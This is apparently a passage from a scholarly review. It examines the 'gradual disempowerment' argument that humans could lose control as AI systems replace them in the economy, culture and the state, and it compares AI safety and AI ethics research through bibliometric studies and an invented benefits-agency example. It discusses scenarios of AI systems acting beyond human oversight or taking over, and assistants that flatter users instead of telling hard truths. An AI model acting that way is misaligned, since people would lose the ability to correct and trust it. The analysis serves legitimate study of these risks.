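Davidson asked why the three systems would not reinforce one another in staying good, given that they start out good. This is a serious difficulty for the fifth claim. If the systems can make one another better as well as worse, the connections between them cannot explain why things get worse. The explanation has to come from the incentives to replace people, and the connections can only spread the damage or speed it up. One of the paper's co-authors had argued earlier in the exchange that culture and the economy could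 easily go wrong together, but that shows only that a decline is possible, not that it is likely.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related objection from social theory. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe feedback that increases the danger and neglect feedback that would reduce it. In their scenarios, society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people in the past have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and changed their course. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but mainly to explain how an automated security force could defeat it. They may be right about the end of the process, but near the beginning workers can still strike and soldiers can still disobey, so an early backlash could have a large effect.

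The amount of time people would have therefore matters. Davidson sees the slow pace as a reason to put off much of the work, since people will understand the problem better once it has started and will have powerful AI to help. Mowshowitz warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years, and that people could lose their last realistic chance to recover control well before they noticed any physical danger.

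### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. One is relative disempowerment, in which people's share of the economy shrinks even though they may be richer than ever. For example, an economy might produce 100 units of output a year and pay 60 of them in wages. If AI then raises output to 300 and wages rise to 75, workers can buy a quarter more than before, but their share of output falls from 60% to 25%.

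Now suppose that output stays at 300, wages fall to 30, and the workers together need 40 to survive. They cannot live on what they earn, although the economy produces three times as much as it once did. This is absolute disempowerment. It could happen because AI companies outbid people for land and energy, or because producers stop making unprofitable goods that people need.

The paper includes a simplified model in which AI takes over every task within a fixed period. Wages rise at first, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks, and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence of safety. But the model assumes that AI will automate every task, which is one of the main points in dispute.

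The invented economy leaves out income from property and payments from the government. In the second case, wages make up 30 of the 300 units, and the other 270 go elsewhere. If workers owned shares that paid them 4% of the 270, they would receive almost 11 more units and could survive. A tax that transferred the same amount to them would also keep them alive. So people would starve in this rich economy only if they owned almost nothing and the government did not help them.

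The example also does not show who makes decisions. In the first case, human shareholders might own all 225 units that do not go to workers, so some people would have lost ground to other people but not to machines. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the activity behind those 225 units would increasingly serve no human purpose. Companies might build vast computing centres to pursue goals that no person chose or could understand.

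Even a complete loss of influence need not be an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from losing every realistic means of regaining it, and permanent disempowerment requires both. It adds that depending on AI does not necessarily lead to disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to be permanent because AI would weaken strikes, votes and revolts, the usual means of recovery. In a comment on the online summary of their paper, Matthew Barnett asked whether a peaceful loss of power would even be bad from an impartial point of view. He observed that the aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. But that influence passed to other people, so the precedent helps Barnett's case only if it would also be good for AI systems to gain the influence that humans lose.

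### Could people live on shares?

Davidson finds the economic argument unconvincing because it infers a loss of economic power from a loss of wages. If AI systems earn no wages, he argues, the income from their work will go to their human owners. If they do earn wages, competition from newly made copies will hold their pay close to the cost of running them, so they will save little. Human owners could also have AI invest for them as skilfully as anyone. He accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so he expects power to pass to a few people rather than to machines.

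Davidson also sees no reason why competition would force owners to give up their property. The owner of a fully automated company can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still keep the profits. This is a strong point against the claim that automation leads to loss of ownership.

Kulveit answered in the comments that it is hard to hold a fair share of an economy that is changing radically. The paper's example is England's landed aristocrats, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. A co-author added that, in 2025, most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another reader replied that such legal barriers would hinder AI investors at least as much as human ones. The barriers can therefore explain why some people fall behind others, but not why people in general would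 fall behind machines.

The exchange about property rights was more favourable to the paper. Kulveit argued that people who live on investments depend more heavily on the state to protect them. Davidson asked why, since all property already depends on the state. Kulveit answered that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. A population that lived entirely on dividends would likewise have no wages to fall back on if a government seized its shares.

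Owners might also keep their legal title but lose control. Kulveit pointed out that Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in what happens to it. Mowshowitz replies similarly to the economist Tyler Cowen, who he thinks wrongly assumes that people will control every AI system because they will own it. Mowshowitz expects many owners to let their systems act independently because supervision slows them down. This adds a premise that is not among the six claims, that owners will hand over decisions in a way they cannot later reverse. Without that premise, share ownership is a good answer to the economic part of the argument, at least for shareholders.

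### Could governments tax AI?

People without shares would need transfers. Davidson says that even if AI systems earned high wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Mowshowitz doubts that officials could tell which income to tax, because AI would be directing nearly everyone's work. A co-author expects AI systems to set up legal entities that blur the line between their own consumption and business spending, as companies sometimes do to avoid tax. But governments already tax company profits without tracing them to particular machines, and could raise those rates. The practical difficulties look manageable as long as a government wants to collect the money and spend it on its citizens.

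The problem of the shifted burden is whether the government would want to support people. To get around this, Davidson proposes that the government give everyone a sum from AI taxes, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly returns. People would then have their own income, and the government would not have to decide every year whether to keep paying them.

This would be safer than an annual payment, because governments usually find it harder to confiscate property than to cut a benefit. But people would still depend on the state to enforce their ownership and write the rules on what they could withdraw. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* sensibly concludes that governments should pass such taxes before they lose the incentive. Voters who still work and pay taxes have more power to secure their future income than unemployed voters would have later.

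### Could aligned assistants protect people?

People might not need their own bargaining power if capable AI bargained for them. Davidson suggests that many problems of political oversight would disappear if everyone had an AI that actively represented their interests. Presidents and chief executives could ask truthful AI assistants where their policies were leading. If they learned that they were about to lose control, they would have strong reason to make a deal with their rivals. He thinks a deal would be fairly easy to reach because only a few countries and companies lead in AI and they deal with one another repeatedly. He guesses that, if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

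Kulveit replied that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts tolerably well, he thinks disempowerment remains possible. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, the danger disappears, but only because the problem is solved by definition. Davidson said he would worry much less even under the first definition, so they disagree about more than what "aligned" means.

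Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions they had not really made. If it served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship. Davidson answered that officials would foresee this and change the AI's goals, and that an AI loyal to the state should pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people. Kulveit believes that leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them, and compared them to Britain's kings, who kept their titles but lost their power. Another reader objected that those kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, and a later revolt drove out James II. The history shows that rulers can lose power while the title survives, but it gives little support to the idea that this happens unnoticed.

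Good advice also helps only if people take it. One co-author said that political leaders already regularly choose bad advisers when better ones are available. Another suggested that someone might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. Rivals who refused could fall behind, and might then feel forced to accept too. The second co-author worried most that safe AI would perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competitors would not use it even if researchers knew how to build it.

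Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies whose customers prefer flattery to hard truths. Truthful products make the companies look bad, so the companies stop selling them, and eventually even their own executives receive no warning. Governments fail to reach an agreement because neither side will let the other's AI inspect its systems. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, partly because companies need accurate AI for their own work and could use it to see the danger.

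His original objection does show that the paper underrates what a good assistant could do for an individual, but it is weaker against problems that need nearly everyone's cooperation. Suppose half the firms in an industry follow their assistants' advice to keep people in charge of major decisions, and the other half ignore it and grow faster. The assistants in the first half have served their owners faithfully, but those owners may still have to choose between handing over control and going out of business.

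### Ecosystem alignment

Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among their proposals, but think that protecting people one at a time will not be enough. They call for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to preserve human values and agency in a society of many interacting people, institutions and AI systems. Ordinary alignment research studies whether one AI system does what somebody intends, while people who design institutions usually assume that humans will staff them. Ecosystem alignment would have to address alignment and institutional design together, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that it might draw on ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems.

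For example, a tenant, a landlord and a housing ministry might each have a loyal AI system. The landlord's system raises the rent as far as the law allows, the tenant's system finds her the cheapest flat, and the ministry's system reports that the market is working efficiently. Tests of each system would find nothing wrong, but they would not show whether tenants as a group could still get the law changed if they thought rents were too high, which is the kind of question ecosystem alignment is about.

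Kulveit and colleagues name this goal but offer no method for reaching it, and they admit that they have no compelling picture of what success would look like. Their definition of alignment makes the task harder. They measure a system by how well it satisfies what people want, but they also accept that culture shapes what people want. The tenants could learn from AI-made culture to be content with having no say over their rents. Such a society might count as well aligned under this definition, even though its people had lost the influence the argument is meant to protect. A theory of ecosystem alignment would therefore have to treat people's power to change their society as valuable apart from their satisfaction with it.

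## How much do the two research communities engage with each other?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely engage with each other, but several of the people who work across both fields write about structural risk. The available measurements compare these two fields as a whole, not structural risk and fairness research specifically. Fairness research is part of AI ethics and shares its main conferences. One would expect fairness and structural risk researchers to read each other, because fairness researchers have long asked who has the power to change an institution, and Kulveit and colleagues now ask the same question about whole societies.

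### Counting papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled 3,555 papers, with a stated cut-off of 9 July 2025. Their 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings since 2018 of two conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). Because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they compiled the 1,780 safety papers by extending an earlier collection with work, including preprints, from a list of 35 laboratories and researchers.

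A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. "Engagement" is how directly the authors address the other field's positions, and "integration" is how far they bring both fields' concerns into one framework. Using the other field's techniques does not count as engagement. An ethics paper about training chatbots on human ratings, which is a safety technique, scores 1 unless its authors discuss what safety researchers think. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, which gives four categories:

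| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Of the papers, 95.4% are disengaged (excluding 19 whose full text was unavailable). An example of coexistence is an experiment in which members of the public deliberated about how a language model should behave. The experimenters used the result to align a model but hardly discussed safety researchers' concerns. As an example of bridging, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2020 paper by Prunkl and Whittlestone, who argued that dividing AI's problems into near-term and long-term ones causes confusion and feeds conflict. The examples of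 confrontation include *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Deborah Raji, Andrew Selbst (first author of the paper on abstraction traps) and others. They argue that fears of losing control over AI presume that AI works, although deployed systems often fail to work.

Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, although the counts are only 26 and 6. About 75% of ethics papers never mention AI safety, while 60% of safety papers never mention AI ethics. Most mentions are brief, and a third of all safety papers mention ethics but still count as disengaged. Among papers that mention the other field, bridging is about equally common on both sides, at 4.8% for ethics and 5.4% for safety. Safety researchers produce more bridging papers mainly because more of them mention the other field.

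### How much the 95% figure means

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can show only that a discussion is missing. Often nobody would expect one. The most common risk in their safety taxonomy is "suboptimal modeling choices", a label they applied 282 times. Researchers have no particular reason to bring up racial discrimination when they are trying to choose better settings for a learning algorithm, or rogue machines when they are comparing two fairness metrics.

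The safety collection is so broad partly because it started from an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, in which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) objected to equating AI safety with existential risk. They searched two academic databases on 1 November 2023, followed up the references of influential papers, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800 papers, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, such as training examples with the wrong labels. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the papers about malevolent superintelligence. They concluded that AI safety continues the tradition of safety engineering in aviation and nuclear power.

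The search terms partly explain this result, because they included every word beginning with "robust", a term statisticians use for any method that tolerates bad data. Still, the review is good evidence that much safety research has nothing to do with human extinction, though poor evidence that safety researchers study society. The largest cluster of words in the titles and abstracts concerned people, health and trust, but the largest group of methods consisted of algorithms tested on data. Many of these researchers seem to have had social reasons for doing technical work.

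The scores are also rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand: all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare categories, and 100 that it had called disengaged. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their scores when the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but their scores were no longer independent of the model's, so the first figures better indicate how reliably anyone can tell bridging from coexistence.

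A check of 100 disengaged papers could also miss many mistakes. If the model had been wrong about only 2% of the 3,364 papers it first called disengaged, the total of 163 engaged papers would be missing 67. More than 93% of papers would still be disengaged, so the main finding would hold, but comparisons among the rare categories might not.

For structural risk, the biggest problem is coverage. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may miss discussion on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where Christiano and Critch published their arguments about whole economies. They also excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", an attempt to bring social science into the field, because they found it unclear what the term meant in practice. Their data end in 2025, so the collection misses much of the debate about gradual disempowerment. The cut-off is given as July, but some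 of the papers they quote are from that October's AIES volume.

### What each field studies alone

In the two collections, only ethics researchers wrote much about racial disparity, facial recognition, algorithmic management of workers, unequal effects of climate change, data collection without consent, and the lack of ways to contest automated decisions. Safety researchers were the only ones who wrote much about catastrophe, collusion between AI agents, self-improving systems, and outsiders tampering with an agent's reward signals.

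The two communities also use different methods. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in its design, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers study the inside of models to see how they compute an answer. Of the two groups, only they try to imagine the world after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Critch's stories about an automated economy are an example, and a researcher publishing at FAccT would have had few colleagues to discuss them with.

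Both fields study explanations, benchmarks, governance and malicious use, but often for different purposes. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can act on, while a safety researcher wants one that lets an engineer predict what the model will do next.

The two communities engage most directly over values. About 30% of bridging papers and 31% of confrontational ones deal with moral reasoning and human preferences, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Bridging papers typically take a safety technique for training a model on human preferences and discuss whose preferences it should use. Confrontational papers express doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. The communities do not engage over technical robustness, which is a subject of 20% of disengaged papers but of none of the 59 bridging or 32 confrontational ones.

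Nearly half of the bridging papers discuss discrimination as a harm, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. Methods for measuring or reducing unfairness, though, are less common in all three rare categories than in disengaged papers. Each difference is too small to be statistically reliable on its own, but together they fit a pattern in which papers cite the other field's concerns more readily than they use its methods.

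### Who writes with whom

Joint work is a sign of contact, as are citations and passing mentions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences since 2020. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Their network links any two people who have written a paper together. It includes 4,564 authors, after excluding everyone with only one paper.

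By their count, 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. The two groups have similar numbers of links, so about half would stay within a field if researchers chose collaborators regardless of field. Researchers therefore strongly prefer to work with others in their own field.

Roytburg and Miller describe these as collaborations between researchers who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but their definitions rule this out. They define a pure safety author as someone whose papers have never matched an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author as someone whose papers have never matched a safety keyword. Two such people cannot have written a paper together, because it would be on both their records, and a keyword from either field would disqualify one of them. The 16.9% of collaborations that cross the divide must involve people whose papers match keywords from both fields,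 whom Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned to the side they lean towards.

Of the 4,564 authors, 51% had matched keywords from both lists. This surely overstates how many people know both fields, because broad terms such as "testing" and "transparency" make it easy to match both lists. But the figure does not suggest that the two communities are completely separate.

The two fields are also closer in the co-authorship network than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" suggests. They counted the steps between researchers through shared co-authors. Of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected within five steps, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were random. (The share of cross-field collaborations is also 16.9%, by coincidence.) The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so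 an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to have a short path to a given safety researcher than to a given colleague in ethics. Part of the apparent divide therefore comes from how loosely ethics researchers are connected to one another. At seven steps, the gap between the fields is no longer statistically significant.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 86.4% when they randomly shuffled the field labels. Most academic networks rely on a few prolific people for their connections, and the divide between safety and ethics increases that reliance only slightly.

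Co-authorship is a strict test of influence, since people can learn a lot from researchers they have never written with. The network also excludes preprints and the ICML 2025 proceedings, which include the shorter version of the gradual disempowerment paper.

One study suggests that safety researchers may be reading more widely. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of titles and abstracts year by year and found that safety papers were moving closer to the average ethics paper, but ethics papers were not moving towards safety in the same way. The researchers warn that AI writing tools may be making all academic prose more alike, although that would probably affect both fields.

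### Did structural-risk researchers borrow the idea?

The two founding papers of 2019 appeared less than two weeks apart, so neither is likely to have borrowed from the other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew on the history of war and nuclear deterrence, and Selbst and colleagues drew on science and technology studies.

Later writers on structural risk did borrow from the social sciences, though mostly from other parts of them. Critch took a concept from sociology, and Kulveit and colleagues relied on political history and cultural evolution theory. These are sound sources for an argument about societies, but a researcher could use all of them without reading any FAccT papers.

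In a one-page *Science* article, *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson explicitly invited researchers to combine the two fields. They called for a sociotechnical approach to AI safety instead of treating it as a technical problem. As their title implies, somebody has to decide what counts as safe, and engineers have no special authority to decide that for everyone else. Curtis and colleagues later wrote a *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2025). Hammond and colleagues cite both works in their 2025 report on the risks of many interacting AI agents.

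Two citations in a long report show little more than awareness. Naming the other field in passing scores 2 on Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's engagement scale, which still counts as low. Overlapping authorship is better evidence of engagement. David Krueger and Deger Turan, two of the six people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also helped write the sociotechnical research agenda. Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative hypothesis, published a paper on algorithmic fairness and structural injustice at AIES in 2022 and co-wrote the multi-agent report. Iason Gabriel, another co-author of that report, had worked on the ethical and social risks of language models and on sociotechnical methods for evaluating AI. Stuart Russell, who told the production web story with Critch, later co-wrote a paper on regulating AI that Roytburg and Miller used as a source for their list of ethics keywords.

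Enough researchers publish in both communities to distort measurements of how much the two engage with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers that engage across the fields with the idea that individually safe systems can be dangerous together, which is close to the central idea of structural risk. To show the fields meeting on this point, they quote a 2024 safety paper, which warns that aligning single agents is not enough when many agents interact, and a 2024 ethics paper, which warns that agents built from the same components could share the same weaknesses. The second paper counts as ethics because FAccT published it. But Alan Chan, Lewis Hammond, David Krueger and Markus Anderljung co-wrote both papers, so the apparent agreement between the two communities in this case comes largely from one group of colleagues writing for two audiences.

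A better test of borrowing is whether an argument depends on the other field's work. Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk does, since she built her scenario from harms that ethics researchers had already described. The argument for gradual disempowerment would be almost the same without that work, because none of its six claims relies on a finding from fairness research.

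## Do the two traditions now share a unit of analysis?

The two traditions only partly share a unit of analysis. Both study institutions and what happens when many AI systems affect the same people. But sociotechnical critics usually judge a particular deployment and the organisation that runs it, while structural-risk researchers usually judge a whole society. A hypothetical government agency that pays disability benefits shows what each approach helps researchers see.

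### One benefits agency, five units

Each year, 60,000 people who qualify for the benefit apply for it, along with many who do not. The agency buys a model that recommends which claims to pay. An engineer tests the model on old claims and finds that it refuses 5% of eligible people, or 3,000 a year. The vendor then supplies a new version that refuses only 4%, or 2,400, so the engineer recommends it.

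A deployment is the model in use, together with the people who work with it and the people it affects. Caseworkers reversed 1,000 of the old version's 3,000 mistaken refusals, and another 800 claimants won appeals, so 1,200 eligible people went without money. The new version makes 2,400 mistaken refusals, but caseworkers trust it more and reverse only 200 of them. Its reasons are also harder to follow, so only 400 claimants win an appeal. The agency's service is therefore worse even though its model is better, since 1,800 eligible people now go without money.

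Someone who studies the institution asks why the agency lets this happen. Ministers have given it a fixed budget and told it to decide every claim within ten days. Managers meet the target by giving caseworkers five minutes for each file instead of twenty. A mistaken refusal also saves the agency money unless the claimant appeals, so the finance department has little reason to look for mistakes. Retraining the caseworkers would not change the budget, the deadline, the time they get for each file or the finance department's incentives.

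An ecosystem is the set of AI systems that the same people encounter. Suppose the housing and childcare agencies buy from the same vendor, and all three agencies wrongly refuse 5% of eligible people. A parent entitled to all three benefits would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of being refused all of them if the agencies' mistakes were unrelated, but a 1 in 20 chance if every mistake came from a shared component that misreads irregular wages. No agency could tell from its own records that the others were refusing the same people.

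The largest unit is society. Suppose the vendor fixes all these faults, and every eligible person in the country gets paid on time. The state now needs a few hundred officials to run its benefits instead of tens of thousands. A government that wanted to cut off its opponents' payments would once have needed many of those officials to cooperate, and some would have refused or told a journalist. Now it could instruct a few technicians to do it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this change as a loss of implicit alignment, and it has happened before any claimant has lost money.

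### Fairness as a property of a bureaucracy

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that fairness researchers should study the institution. Like Selbst and colleagues seven years earlier, he argues that fairness belongs to the whole decision-making system, so looking for it in the algorithm is a category error. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and then moved on to other subjects, also thinks the fairness movement has done very little to prevent harm from automated decisions.

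Part of his explanation is that fairness researchers compare groups and neglect questions that no comparison can settle. If COMPAS had treated Black and white defendants identically, people could still object to jailing someone for a crime he might commit in future. Hiring-software companies advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its software predicts job performance. Journalists at Bavaria's public broadcaster found that one video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Employers use such tools mainly for low-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, so the burden falls mostly on poorer applicants, which a fairness test of a single tool cannot detect.

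Research by Megan Stevenson, which Narayanan cites, is good evidence for choosing a larger unit. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black ones, although the scores were no more racially biased than the judges. Judges in mostly white rural counties had become more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. Neither a test of the score nor a study of one county's courts would have found the disparity.

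Narayanan proposes that researchers study "algorithmic bureaucracies", a term he takes from earlier work. He uses "bureaucracy" neutrally, for any public or private organisation in which senior people make policies and junior staff apply them. Officials in a traditional bureaucracy rarely agree on their goals in advance, and work them out while arguing over particular policies. But a machine-learning model needs a goal from the start, such as predicting which claims an auditor would reject. If officials don't choose that goal, engineers may pick whatever is technically convenient.

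Automation also changes how the organisation applies its policies. A caseworker who meets an unusual claim can reconsider what the rule is for, but software applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with high confidence in a wrong answer, and cannot learn from the case until somebody corrects it. Narayanan therefore emphasises explanations and appeals. He cites the Netherlands, where the prime minister and his cabinet resigned in 2021 over a scandal involving an automated system that accused people of welfare fraud.

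Researchers who take the bureaucracy as the unit can compare more than just models. Narayanan suggests measuring the cost of human review and appeals, which he has rarely seen done. In the invented agency, the new model made 600 fewer mistakes, but caseworkers and appeals corrected 1,200 fewer, so 600 more went uncorrected. Narayanan also cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo, who showed that under certain conditions a welfare programme does more good by helping more people than by predicting more accurately who needs help most.

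The essay is a research agenda and contains no worked model of an algorithmic bureaucracy. Narayanan wants researchers to include the "wider societal context", but his examples are particular kinds of decision, such as those about bail, hiring and organ transplants. He does not ask what happens to citizens' influence when the bureaucracy needs fewer people.

### Lessons from earlier disasters

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) come to focus on the institution through the study of industrial accidents. They count staff, incentives, purchasing practices and political and economic forces as parts of an AI system, and argue that only this whole system can be safe or unsafe. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model separates two groups, such as eligible and ineligible claimants. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book in which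 Ralph Nader attacked the car industry for blaming crashes on drivers and roads.

They draw six lessons from past disasters. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, constantly rush, discourage bad news, assume that a system is safe if its parts are, and let operators take the blame. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, the risk department found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The benefits agency would be doing much the same if its managers found too many mistaken refusals and responded by changing the definition of a mistaken refusal.

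Kroll and colleagues also discuss the 2018 Uber crash, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced to pressures on the company's engineers. Kroll and colleagues ask why prosecutors charged the safety driver, since people who only monitor a machine tend to lose concentration. They call her a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. The accounts differ on whether the car recognised the victim, but in this case both traditions explain the crash by studying the same object, the company and the arrangements under which it tests its cars.

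Most of the paper's cases are failures, but haste and fear of bad news may be just as common in organisations that never suffer a disaster. The cases therefore do not show how much these conditions raise the risk of accidents, though they make it plausible that the conditions contribute. Kroll and colleagues partly make up for this by citing research on organisations with strong safety records, which tend to investigate small irregularities before they grow.

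Kroll and colleagues reject talk of risk "from AI" that treats AI as a disaster in itself or concerns hypothetical inventions, especially when it distracts from how risk arises in real systems. This objection applies more clearly to the paperclip story than to gradual disempowerment, which concerns relations among companies, governments and machines. They also accept that the boundary between a system and its environment is hard to fix, so they have no obvious reason not to treat an economy as a system. They could still object that a fully automated economy does not exist yet, but that is a dispute about evidence, which people could have even if they agreed on the unit of analysis.

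### Where the units overlap

Researchers who look beyond the model are a minority in AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers in the field mainly study the technical capabilities of models and algorithms. Narayanan complains that even many fairness researchers still treat fairness as a statistical property of a model. The table compares only structural-risk researchers and sociotechnical critics, and shows where most of their work lies.

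| Unit | Question in the benefits case | Sociotechnical critics | Structural-risk researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | How many eligible people does it refuse? | Consider it too narrow | Consider it too narrow |
| Deployment | How many go unpaid after review and appeal? | Main subject | Occasional example |
| Institution | What do the budget and targets reward? | Main subject | Frequent subject, often as a competitor or part of the state |
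| Ecosystem | Who loses every benefit at once? | Growing subject | Main subject, often as interacting agents |
| Society | Can citizens still restrain a state that needs few officials? | Usually part of the explanation | Main subject |

The two traditions differ most in the role they give society, although both write about it often. Roytburg and Miller describe AI ethics as tracing failures to social and technical systems that reproduce historical inequalities. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a model that used past spending to estimate how much care patients needed. Black Americans spend less on healthcare than white Americans with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. In this explanation, an unequal society causes the harm and particular patients suffer it, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with harm to society itself.

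### From alignment decisions to institutions

Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, work between the two traditions. They start with alignment, the central subject of AI safety, and trace it to decisions made in organisations. A company that trains a chatbot on human ratings has to decide whom to hire as raters, what instructions to give them and what to do when they disagree. Sarkar and Faik object that researchers usually reduce the values in such a system to individual preferences. They ask why the company's choices seemed reasonable to the people who made them.

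Their answer uses "institutional logics", an idea from organisation studies. An institutional logic is a set of assumptions and practices that shapes which decisions people see as sensible and legitimate. Someone following a market logic asks whether a choice will increase profit, while someone following a professional logic asks whether it meets the standards of the trade. Caseworkers and the software vendor in the benefits example could therefore disagree about what makes a decision good, even if they had the same facts.

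The method has five steps. The analyst first identifies the logics behind the alignment decisions, then checks whether a secondary logic constrains those decisions or merely supplies attractive language. Third, the analyst examines how the finished system might spread its logic to other organisations, and fourth, how outside pressure changes the decisions. Finally, the analyst uses a table that links each logic to typical dangers and harms, and considers which of them the deployment prevents.

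Sarkar and Faik apply the method only to a hypothetical case, in which a university hires a company to provide AI tutoring. The company controls the training data and safety principles, and the university can adjust little more than the AI tutor's instructions and who has access. They conclude that a market logic and a professional logic jointly guide the project. Academics on the oversight committee might protect teaching standards, but nobody protects the graduate tutors' jobs or their rights over the old tutoring records used to train the system. Unless the university keeps commercial and academic decisions apart, market reasoning could also spread into research.

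The example shows a weakness in the second step. Sarkar and Faik say that a logic is more likely to be genuine if it lasts, and they count the company's long contract as evidence that the professional logic lasts. But a long contract could equally mean that the university is stuck in a commercial deal. Better evidence would be a case where a cheaper option was rejected because of professional standards.

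The paper still connects a training decision to an organisation, and the organisation to what Sarkar and Faik call a field, such as all the universities, funders and accreditors in higher education. A field lies between an institution and a society, and both traditions have something to study there. But Sarkar and Faik's vocabulary makes the two traditions look closer than they are, because they use "structural risk" to mean a danger typical of one kind of institution, such as surveillance by states. Such a danger does not necessarily meet Shah and colleagues' definition of the term.

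### Naming a system and modelling it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a sociotechnical system as a set of AI systems, humans, institutions, infrastructure and incentives, but says that this list does not specify their relationships and is not a complete causal model. Kroll and colleagues' definition is a longer list with the same limitations.

A list of a system's parts leaves out the relationships between them, and those relationships can reverse the outcome. Benefits agencies in two countries could have the same model, caseworkers, appeals office, inspectors and budget. In one country, inspectors check refused claims and fine the agency for each eligible person it turned away. In the other, they check paid claims and fine it for each payment to someone ineligible. The first agency has a reason to pay doubtful claims, while the second has a reason to refuse them.

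Kroll and colleagues recommend the engineer Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, a method that does describe relationships. An analyst maps which parts of a system can control others and what information the controlling parts get back, then looks for ways the system could reach a dangerous state. In the second country, the map would show that managers learn about mistaken refusals only from people who appeal. If appealing became harder, the agency's record would appear to improve. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether the method suits AI systems, which learn much of their behaviour from data. They also warn that the method's conclusions hold only within the boundary the analyst has drawn.

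*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* draws on Leveson too, and both papers use Charles Perrow's work on accidents in complex, tightly connected systems. They therefore share a theory of how accidents happen, even though one is about human extinction and the other dismisses such talk. Neither provides a working model of a society. Structural-risk researchers have specified some relationships, such as Critch's competitive control loops and Kulveit and colleagues' model of wages under automation, but only by leaving out nearly everything a caseworker would recognise from their work.

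### Are "humanity" and "the economy" abstractions too?

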